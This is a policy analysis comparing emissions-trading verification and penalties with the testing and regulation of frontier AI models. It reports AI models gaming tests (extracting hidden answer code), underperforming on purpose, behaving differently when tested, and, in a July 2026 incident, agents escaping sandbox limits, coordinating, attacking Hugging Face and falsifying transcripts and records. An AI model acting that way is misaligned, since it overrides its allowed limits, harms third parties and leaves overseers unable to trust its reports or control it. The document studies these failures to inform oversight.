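In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. The grades so far offer little evidence that this is working. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four got a lower grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. A new reviewer and two extra indicators may explain some of the change, and standards might have fallen further without the index. But xAI, which had answered the survey for every earlier edition, did not answer it for this edition.

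### Grading the evidence about a model

A graded score could add information to a verifier's opinion if it measured the strength of the evidence about one model. Suppose two developers run the hypothetical cyber evaluation from earlier sections. Each reports that its model broke into four networks, below the threshold of six, and each gets a satisfactory opinion. The first developer's engineers worked hard on elicitation for the full four weeks, while the second developer's engineers put in the same hours but tried few new approaches. The opinions look identical, although the second developer's low score is much less convincing.

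A grader might mark each test from 0 to 4 for its records, its elicitation and the access it gave outsiders:

first developer = (3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3

second developer = (4 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3

The second developer's excellent records raise its average, which hides the problem. Capping the overall grade at the mark for elicitation would be better, because good records can't make up for a weak attempt to find the ability. The second developer would then get a 1.

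The verifier is best placed to give these marks because it has seen the full logs, whereas a public rater would have to work from a redacted report. But a verifier chosen by the developer might mark generously. Publishing the separate marks, with reasons, would let independent raters challenge them and show readers where they disagreed with the verifier.

The grade should not replace the threshold. A model that breaks into six networks needs stronger safeguards even if the developer tested it very well. A low grade would matter most for a model that passed, since a regulator could send it to a second team for more testing. Large customers could also use the grades, but the carbon market gives little reason to rely on those customers. Many buyers there kept paying extra for forest credits after journalists exposed problems with the credits.

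## Regulators' own checks, penalties and the compliance record

An operator in emissions trading can't ignore its regulator the way a company buying carbon credits can ignore a poor rating. The regulator can reject a report that a verifier has approved, inspect the plant and fine the operator. In the EU, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions hand over enough allowances on time to cover the emissions they report, but this doesn't show that their reports are accurate. The EU's automatic penalty doesn't apply to a verified report that later turns out to be too low. AI developers face fewer sanctions, and few of those depend on whether a test report is true.

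### How much European regulators check

Every year, each country in the EU ETS has to tell the European Commission how it enforces the rules. The Commission's *Technical information* (2025) compiles the answers for 2024. For six countries, the table gives the share of plants' emissions reports that the authorities checked in each of three ways, on top of the verifiers' work.

| Country | Compared with the monitoring plan | Compared with other data | Analysed in detail |
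|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Belgium | 7% | 30% | 10% |
| Austria | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Germany | 100% | No figure | 27% |
| France | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Poland | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Fourteen of the 24 countries that gave a figure for detailed analysis said they had analysed every report in detail. A low share doesn't necessarily mean weak supervision. Sweden, for example, compared every report with other data and could have used the results to choose which ones to study closely. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise every regulator to keep enough staff of its own to recheck reported data. They found that some governments recheck every report, while others recheck only those they consider risky.

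Countries may also mean different things by a detailed analysis. France analysed less than a third of its reports in detail but accounted for 30 of the 37 verified reports that authorities rejected in 2024. The Netherlands analysed all of its reports in detail and rejected none. It seems likely that some authorities reject a faulty report while others ask the operator to correct it, although French operators might instead have submitted worse reports.

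Eighteen countries inspected plants on site, but Germany, which earned more from auctioning allowances than any other member state, did not. The European Court of Auditors had already concluded in 2015 that member states had not always implemented monitoring, reporting and verification well in the system's second phase (2008–2012), and that their methods still differed too much.

Verifiers rarely lose their licences. There were 94 licensed verifiers for plants in 2024, and accreditation bodies suspended one verifier, narrowed the licences of two and withdrew none. In its review of the carbon market in 2024, the European Commission (2025) takes this as evidence that verifiers follow the rules. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if accreditation bodies were lenient. Only four countries recorded any complaints about verifiers, and 21 of the 45 complaints came from Spain, so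 some authorities probably look harder for faults than others.

### What a missing allowance costs in Europe

Inflation has raised the €100 penalty for each missing tonne to about €118 in 2026, according to Greenly, a company that sells carbon accounting services. At the July 2026 allowance price, a plant that was 10,000 tonnes short would pay this, including the allowances it still owed:

penalty = 10,000 × €118 = €1,180,000

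missing allowances = 10,000 × €78.58 = €785,800

total = €1,965,800

Buying the allowances on time would have cost only €785,800. An operator can't gain by waiting for the price to fall, because even if allowances later became free, the penalty alone would be more than they cost in July.

Member states must also publish the names of operators that surrender too few allowances. Eight countries told the Commission that they can imprison people for breaking the rules on plants, and six said that they stop operators from selling allowances when they find irregularities.

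The automatic penalty does not apply if an operator surrenders enough allowances to cover its verified emissions and the authority later discovers that the report was too low. The EU's Court of Justice established this rule in a 2015 case about the German sugar company Nordzucker. A plant that hides 10,000 tonnes of emissions from its verifier therefore avoids the automatic penalty if it surrenders enough allowances to match the false report. Each country decides how to punish the operator instead.

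A country might choose to charge the same €118 a tonne. The plant would then gain €785,800 if nobody noticed and lose €1,180,000 if somebody did, since it would have to buy the missing allowances in either an honest year or a dishonest one that came to light. Cheating would lose money on average only if the chance of detection was higher than this:

785,800 ÷ (785,800 + 1,180,000) = 40%

An operator in a country that analyses a tenth of its reports in detail might reasonably expect the regulator to have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding an error, unless it thought the verifier would catch it first. Publicity and the threat of prison add to the deterrent, but a penalty that works well against surrendering too few allowances may be too small to deter under-reporting of emissions.

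### The American penalty and electronic checks

The Acid Rain Program has a much larger automatic penalty. The 1990 law set it at $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each ton not covered by an allowance, and the operator also loses one of the next year's allowances for each of those tons. Allowances often cost between $100 and $200 in the 1990s, so the penalty was at least ten times the price. The EU's penalty is about one and a half times the July 2026 allowance price.

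The programme has no yearly outside verifier. Plants send their hourly readings to EPA electronically every quarter, and EPA's software checks for missing hours, overdue equipment tests and calculation errors. EPA can then question a figure months before the operator has to surrender allowances for those emissions. The software can run these checks because every plant reports in the same format, but it can't detect a flow monitor that passes its tests and still reads low, so EPA staff also audit some monitors in person.

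Operators have almost always held enough allowances, and compliance has been close to 100% for most of the programme's history. In the early years this was good evidence that the system worked, because allowances had a real cost. It is much weaker evidence today, because many coal plants have closed or installed scrubbers and total emissions have fallen to around a tenth of the 8.95 million tons that the cap permits. Complying now costs operators almost nothing, so they have little reason to break the rules.

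### Europe's compliance figures

In the EU ETS, plants reported 1,033.2 million tonnes of verified emissions for 2024 and surrendered 1,029.8 million allowances, according to the European Commission. The shortfall was about 3.4 million tonnes, or 0.33%. Airlines fell short by about 1%. Shipping companies, surrendering allowances for the first time, covered more than 99% of what they owed by the deadline.

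The failures were few but expensive:

| Outcome in the 2024 cycle | Plants |
|---|---|
| Authority made its own conservative estimate of emissions | 62 plants in 12 countries |
| Authority fined the operator for missing allowances | 31 plants in 9 countries |
| Breaches of emissions duties | 47 in 12 countries, leading to 36 penalties worth €476.5 million, as well as warnings |

The Commission says the 62 plants were about 0.55% of the total, but they were 0.71% of the 8,704 plants it counted. Authorities made 87 estimates for these plants, 33 for emissions in 2024 and 54 for earlier years, so a missing or unacceptable report can remain unresolved for a long time.

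Some operators also fail to pay. *EU Commission Failing to Enforce EU ETS Non-Compliance Penalties, FoIs Show*, by the energy price reporting company OPIS, reports that the ISD Power coal plant in Hungary did not pay for 4.15 million tonnes of emissions and the Liberty Ostrava steelworks in Czechia did not pay for 1.3 million. At the basic rate of €100 a tonne, they would owe €545 million in penalties, more than all the penalties that countries reported for plants in the 2024 cycle. Documents obtained by OPIS suggest that the Commission made little attempt to get the two governments to enforce the rules.

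Cases like these are easy to overlook when the compliance rate is above 99%. They also show that any fine has a limit, because a company in financial trouble may be unable to pay it. Such companies may also be the most tempted to skip buying allowances.

### Deposits and monitors in Surat

A pollution market in the Indian city of Surat avoided part of this problem by requiring each plant to pay a deposit in advance. The regulator could deduct from it the charge for any emissions that the plant's permits didn't cover.

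In 2025, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues published the results of an experiment with this market. The permits covered particulates, the dust and soot from factory chimneys. The researchers randomly assigned some of 317 plants to the market and left the rest under the existing concentration limits. Plants in both groups had continuous monitors in their chimneys, so the researchers could compare the two groups' emissions.

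Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. They also emitted 20–30% less than the other plants. For a given level of emissions, the market cut the cost of controlling pollution by an estimated 11–14%, because plants that could clean up cheaply sold permits to those that could not.

Surat is in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues had found auditors reporting false readings a few years earlier. The market's success there suggests that a state with a poor record of honest reporting can still run an emissions market. The comparison between the two groups also makes this stronger evidence than Europe's 99%, which has no control group. However, the figures for both permit compliance and the fall in pollution come from the plants' monitors. Only plants in the market had to buy permits for what their monitors recorded, so they had more reason to tamper with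 them. The result is most convincing if the regulator prevented tampering.

### What a high compliance rate proves

A compliance rate compares the emissions an operator reports with the allowances it surrenders. An operator that reports only half its emissions and surrenders allowances for that half counts as fully compliant. The false audits in Gujarat show how misleading official compliance figures can be.

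European reports, which verifiers can check against fuel invoices, are probably much more accurate. But a plant can comply fully without using the most accurate method. In 2024, 97 of the largest plants (17.1% of category C) used a lower tier for at least one measurement than the rules normally require.

Small errors matter because the changes governments are trying to measure are also small. Emissions in the EU ETS fell by around 2% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). If plants had started understating their emissions by 2% that year, they would have reported about the same fall even if their actual emissions had not changed. If every plant had understated its emissions by 2% in both years, this would not have created a false fall, because both totals would be too low by the same proportion.

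Independent measurements can reveal such errors. Quick found them by comparing fuel records with chimney monitor readings in an American programme with nearly perfect compliance. Satellite data have cast doubt on some Chinese plants' sulphur dioxide readings, but satellites are harder to use for carbon dioxide because one plant adds only slightly to the large amount already in the air.

Fuel records are a more practical check for most European plants. Eighteen countries told the European Commission that they compared at least some reports with other data, and 12 of them did so for every report. The published figures give the share of reports that each authority compared, but not how often it found differences or how large they were. Readers could judge accuracy far better from those results than from another compliance rate.

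A random sample would be even better, because authorities that check only suspicious plants can't estimate how many errors the rest contain. If the Commission sent new teams to recheck 300 of the 8,704 plants, chosen at random, and they found no material misstatement, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of reports were materially wrong (3 ÷ 300). The teams would be repeating about 3.4% of one year's verifications.

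### Sanctions on AI developers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an AI regulator such powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, and refusing it access to a model. Developers of the most powerful models would also break the law by skipping the tests it requires. Unlike the €100 penalty, the fine is not automatic. The Commission must first build a case, which includes showing that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

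The American measures are weaker or have not taken effect. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers, but only from 2028. The White House accord that several large developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. The FRONTIER Act, the federal licensing bill, has not become law.

California has used older laws instead. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

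IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

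According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would be:

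80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached, and arrive at a much larger one. The state's other demands may matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

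### What a false or missing test report would trigger

Suppose a developer runs the hypothetical cyber evaluation from earlier sections. Its model breaks into seven networks, above the threshold of six for stronger safeguards, but the developer reports four. Another developer never files a report. The table shows what each would face at the end of 2026.

| Measure | False report | Missing report |
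|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possible fine if the developer gave the figure in answer to a formal request | Possible fine if the Commission had formally requested it, or if the developer had skipped required tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | No audit until 2028 | No audit until 2028 |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Possible penalty if the figure misled the public | Probably nothing, unless the developer had claimed to have done the tests |

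Unlike these measures, Europe's penalty for missing allowances depends on a simple count and a date. An AI regulator could penalise missing test reports in a similar way, since it can tell whether a report has arrived without an investigation. It could charge a fixed sum for each day of delay, large enough that a developer would not profit from releasing the model before submitting the report.

The penalty for a false report should be much larger than the penalty for a late one, because the chance that anyone discovers the falsehood may be low. Otherwise a developer about to miss the deadline would do better to make up a score.

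The regulator should also treat developers more leniently when they report their own failures. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If every incident a developer discloses becomes a violation, while an incident it never investigates carries no penalty, developers will have an incentive to monitor their agents less closely. A lower penalty for prompt disclosure would reduce that incentive, provided the developer still had to fix the problem and faced a much higher penalty for anything it hid.

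## Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

A regulator can punish a false report only if it can establish what the correct figure or result was. It usually can for emissions, because a tonne means the same to everyone and fuel purchases are invoiced. AI tests differ from emissions reports in seven ways that affect every step, from the test plan to the penalty. Most make a low score less reassuring than a low emissions figure, although AI is easier to check in some respects.

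### A score has no agreed unit

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The test has over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

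METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
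| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. If emissions figures varied as much, the gas-fired power station from earlier sections might be recorded as emitting 268,800 tonnes or 6.4 million tonnes, depending on the definition used.

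Estimates can be imprecise even without a dispute over cheating. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The power station's gas meter, by contrast, must be accurate to within 1.5%.

However, the tonne is partly a convention too. Governments convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalent using factors that scientists have revised several times, and trading works because everyone uses the same factors. Evaluators could similarly agree on how to score cheating before they start testing.

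Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the test is for. If a company wants to know whether a model can do honest programming work, it should. In a cyber evaluation, however, a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown the ability the testers are looking for. A developer should therefore report the score both with cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success, and use the higher score to decide on safeguards. Christoph's compute permits avoid this problem, but they measure compute rather than what a model can do.

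### A test gives only a lower bound

A gas meter's error is limited in both directions, whereas a test score shows only the least a model can do, and better elicitation may reveal more. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because people had told it to or to improve its chances of release, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

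The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible because the software flaw the model was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. If all 198 were impossible, a model that solved 350 tasks would have solved 50% of the 700 possible tasks, rather than 39% of the full set.

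A lower bound on a model's capability is still enough to show that the model has crossed a threshold. If the bound falls below the threshold, evaluators can add a margin for incomplete testing or look for other evidence of how capable the model might be. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

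This judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI supplied some of the scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A trend is also least reliable when a model improves unusually fast, which is when a regulator most needs an upper limit.

### Models can recognise a test

Coal burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring the smoke, but AI models can often detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025, in a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Models also tended to classify too many interactions as tests.

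Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to measure both this awareness and how easily models recognise a particular test.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

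Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its idea of the test's purpose mattered. The test measured whether models respected warnings. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they had worked this out, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The comparison with real use is approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result shows that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as less.

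Some evaluators already withhold judgement when a model seems to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one that declined to assess a model's alignment for this reason. This resembles a European verifier's opinion that the scope of its work was too limited. The same paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested, so refusing every such assessment would be excessive.

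Machines other than AI models have also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators can similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap.

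That works better for everyday behaviour than for dangerous abilities. Few ordinary users ask a model to carry out a serious cyberattack, and a comparison made after one succeeds comes too late. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore describes two other methods alongside fixed tests: monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively search for failures. According to Infobae, those audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and fabricating records.

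### Ability leaves no fuel bill

Nearly all the carbon in the gas a power station burns leaves through the chimney as carbon dioxide, so a verifier can use fuel invoices to detect hidden emissions. No similar physical law connects what goes into an AI model with what it can do. For example, a better prompt can raise a model's score without any extra training or any purchase that would appear in a supplier's records.

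Physical checks can still verify part of a developer's account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers methods such as using analogue sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre does, and repeating part of a recorded workload. If the sensors showed much more activity than the developer's logs, an inspector could look for an omitted training run or test, but the sensors would not show what the model had learned.

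Victims can also provide evidence. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Such evidence doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, but it only exists after someone has been harmed.

### One mistake can matter on its own

Random errors in emissions reports largely cancel out. Suppose 100 plants of equal size each have an independent error of 5%:

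error in the total = 5% ÷ √100 = 0.5%

Now suppose evaluators reach 100 separate conclusions that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and each conclusion has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Being right about 99 abilities does not reduce the harm if the model has the remaining one and somebody uses it. Averages can be just as misleading for behaviour. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents took no part, but the company was still attacked.

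The contrast with emissions is weaker when errors share a cause. If every plant used a flow measurement that read 5% low, the total would be 5% low as well. And a missed ability doesn't have to lead to harm, because a developer can have other protections. If tests have a 10% chance of missing an ability and monitoring has a 10% chance of failing to stop its misuse, both will fail only 1% of the time:

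10% × 10% = 1%

This holds only if the two failures are independent. A model that can conceal an ability from its testers might also be good at avoiding monitors. Outsiders should therefore test the two protections together as well as separately, and spend most of their time on the abilities that could do the worst damage.

### Some harm cannot be made good

An operator that is 1,000 allowances short still has to hand over the missing allowances later. The delay does very little harm to the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that avoiding a tonne next year nearly offsets a tonne emitted this year. An AI developer can't compensate for a harmful release by making next year's model safer.

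The July attack had at least one effect of this kind. According to OpenAI, agents copied some private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company can remove such a dataset, but it can't be sure of removing every copy others have made.

How much a developer can undo depends on how it releases the model. It can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the files of the research model mainly responsible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model.

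An emissions verifier can finish after the year is over because the operator can still pay for what it emitted. An evaluator of an open-weight model has to finish before release because the developer can't recall the weights afterward. For a model on the developer's servers, a small first release with close monitoring could reasonably go ahead while some of the checks continue.

### The test itself can cause damage

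Reading a gas meter doesn't release carbon dioxide, whereas testing an AI model for hacking ability means giving it hacking tasks. In July 2026, one such test at OpenAI had consequences well beyond the test itself.

OpenAI was testing several models, including one that it used only for internal research, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, separate copies that each carried out a task on its own. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring software, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

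The agents believed the scoring would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so their attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after the main attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the attack, the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

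AI development also moves much faster than operations at a power station change. OpenAI began training the new research models in May and June, and the attack took place in July. Those models were not meant for release, so a check before release would have missed them, and a yearly audit would probably have come too late. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

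A regime for AI needs to check containment before the test begins. The test plan should list who has tried to break out of the test environment, who is watching the agents and who can stop the run. Outsiders can do this work. GovAI reports that in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. GovAI also wants serious incidents and major changes to trigger extra investigations.

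### Where AI is easier to check

An AI regulator would have perhaps 15 developers of the riskiest models to check, whereas European emissions trading covers thousands of plants. If each developer produced ten test reports a year, the regulator could examine all 150 in detail.

AI tests also leave much fuller records than a chimney does. The investigators of the July attack had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

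However, these records are not completely reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that its data missed a small fraction of the activity. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

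More records don't necessarily help. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

Finally, evaluators can repeat an AI test on a stored model, hundreds of times if necessary. This advantage depends on access to the model. GovAI notes that the outsiders who investigated the July attack could not query the model involved, so they had to work mostly from its records.

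### Five claims, from tonne to baseline

Emissions trading is a good guide to checking only some of the claims developers make about their models. The table rates five typical claims from 0 (like a metered tonne, which a verifier can confirm from records) to 10 (like an offset baseline, which nobody can observe). The ratings are rough judgements, and their order matters more than the exact figures.

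| Claim | Place on the scale | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran the whole test plan on the model we released." | 1 | Logs, computing records and the model's digital fingerprint |
| "The model broke into four of the 20 networks." | 2 | The same logs, with an agreed rule on cheating |
| "This model lacks the capability." | 6 | Further attempts by other teams |
| "These safeguards suffice." | 8 | Simulated attacks, then experience after release |
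| "Releasing this model adds little risk." | 10 | Nothing directly |

The first claim is about events that have already happened on the developer's computers, so an outsider can check them much as a verifier checks a gas bill. The claim scores 1 instead of 0 because a developer could leave a run out of its logs and agents can falsify transcripts.

The second claim also depends on how the test is scored. The GPT-5.6 Sol case shows how much scoring can matter, but evaluators can settle the question by writing the scoring rule into the test plan. Whether the model recognised the test or held back does not affect this claim, because it covers only what the model did.

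The claim that a model lacks a capability is more like an emissions baseline than a measured tonne of emissions, because it depends on what the model would have done with better elicitation or more willingness, which no log can record. The claim scores 6 rather than higher because another team can disprove it by getting the same model to show the capability, and each serious attempt that fails makes it more believable.

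A developer can lower this claim's score by narrowing it. "Two engineers could not get the model into more than four networks in four weeks" would score about 2. A regulator would then have to decide openly how much further a determined attacker might get, instead of accepting the developer's answer as if it were part of the measurement.

"These safeguards suffice" is closer still to a baseline, because it also depends on people outside the test. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts to get past a model's filters and all of them fail. If one attempt in 1,000 would really succeed, the team still had a good chance of seeing no successes:

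0.999^1,000 = 37%

Attackers who made 100,000 similar attempts would succeed about 100 times, and they might also invent methods the team had not thought of. No test can determine how much remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody must decide. The claim scores 8 rather than 10 because misuse after release can prove it wrong, though other people would be harmed.

The last claim has the same structure as an offset credit. A developer might argue that a release does little harm because attackers could use similar models anyway:

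added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose 10 serious attacks a year would occur with the model available, and the developer estimates that 9 would occur without it. The release then appears to add 1 attack a year. If the true baseline were 6, the release would add 4. Comparing the model with its rivals can help evaluators judge whether the estimate is plausible. But once the developer has released the model, nobody can observe how many attacks would have occurred without it, and the developer has the same reason as the owner of a forest project to choose a high baseline.
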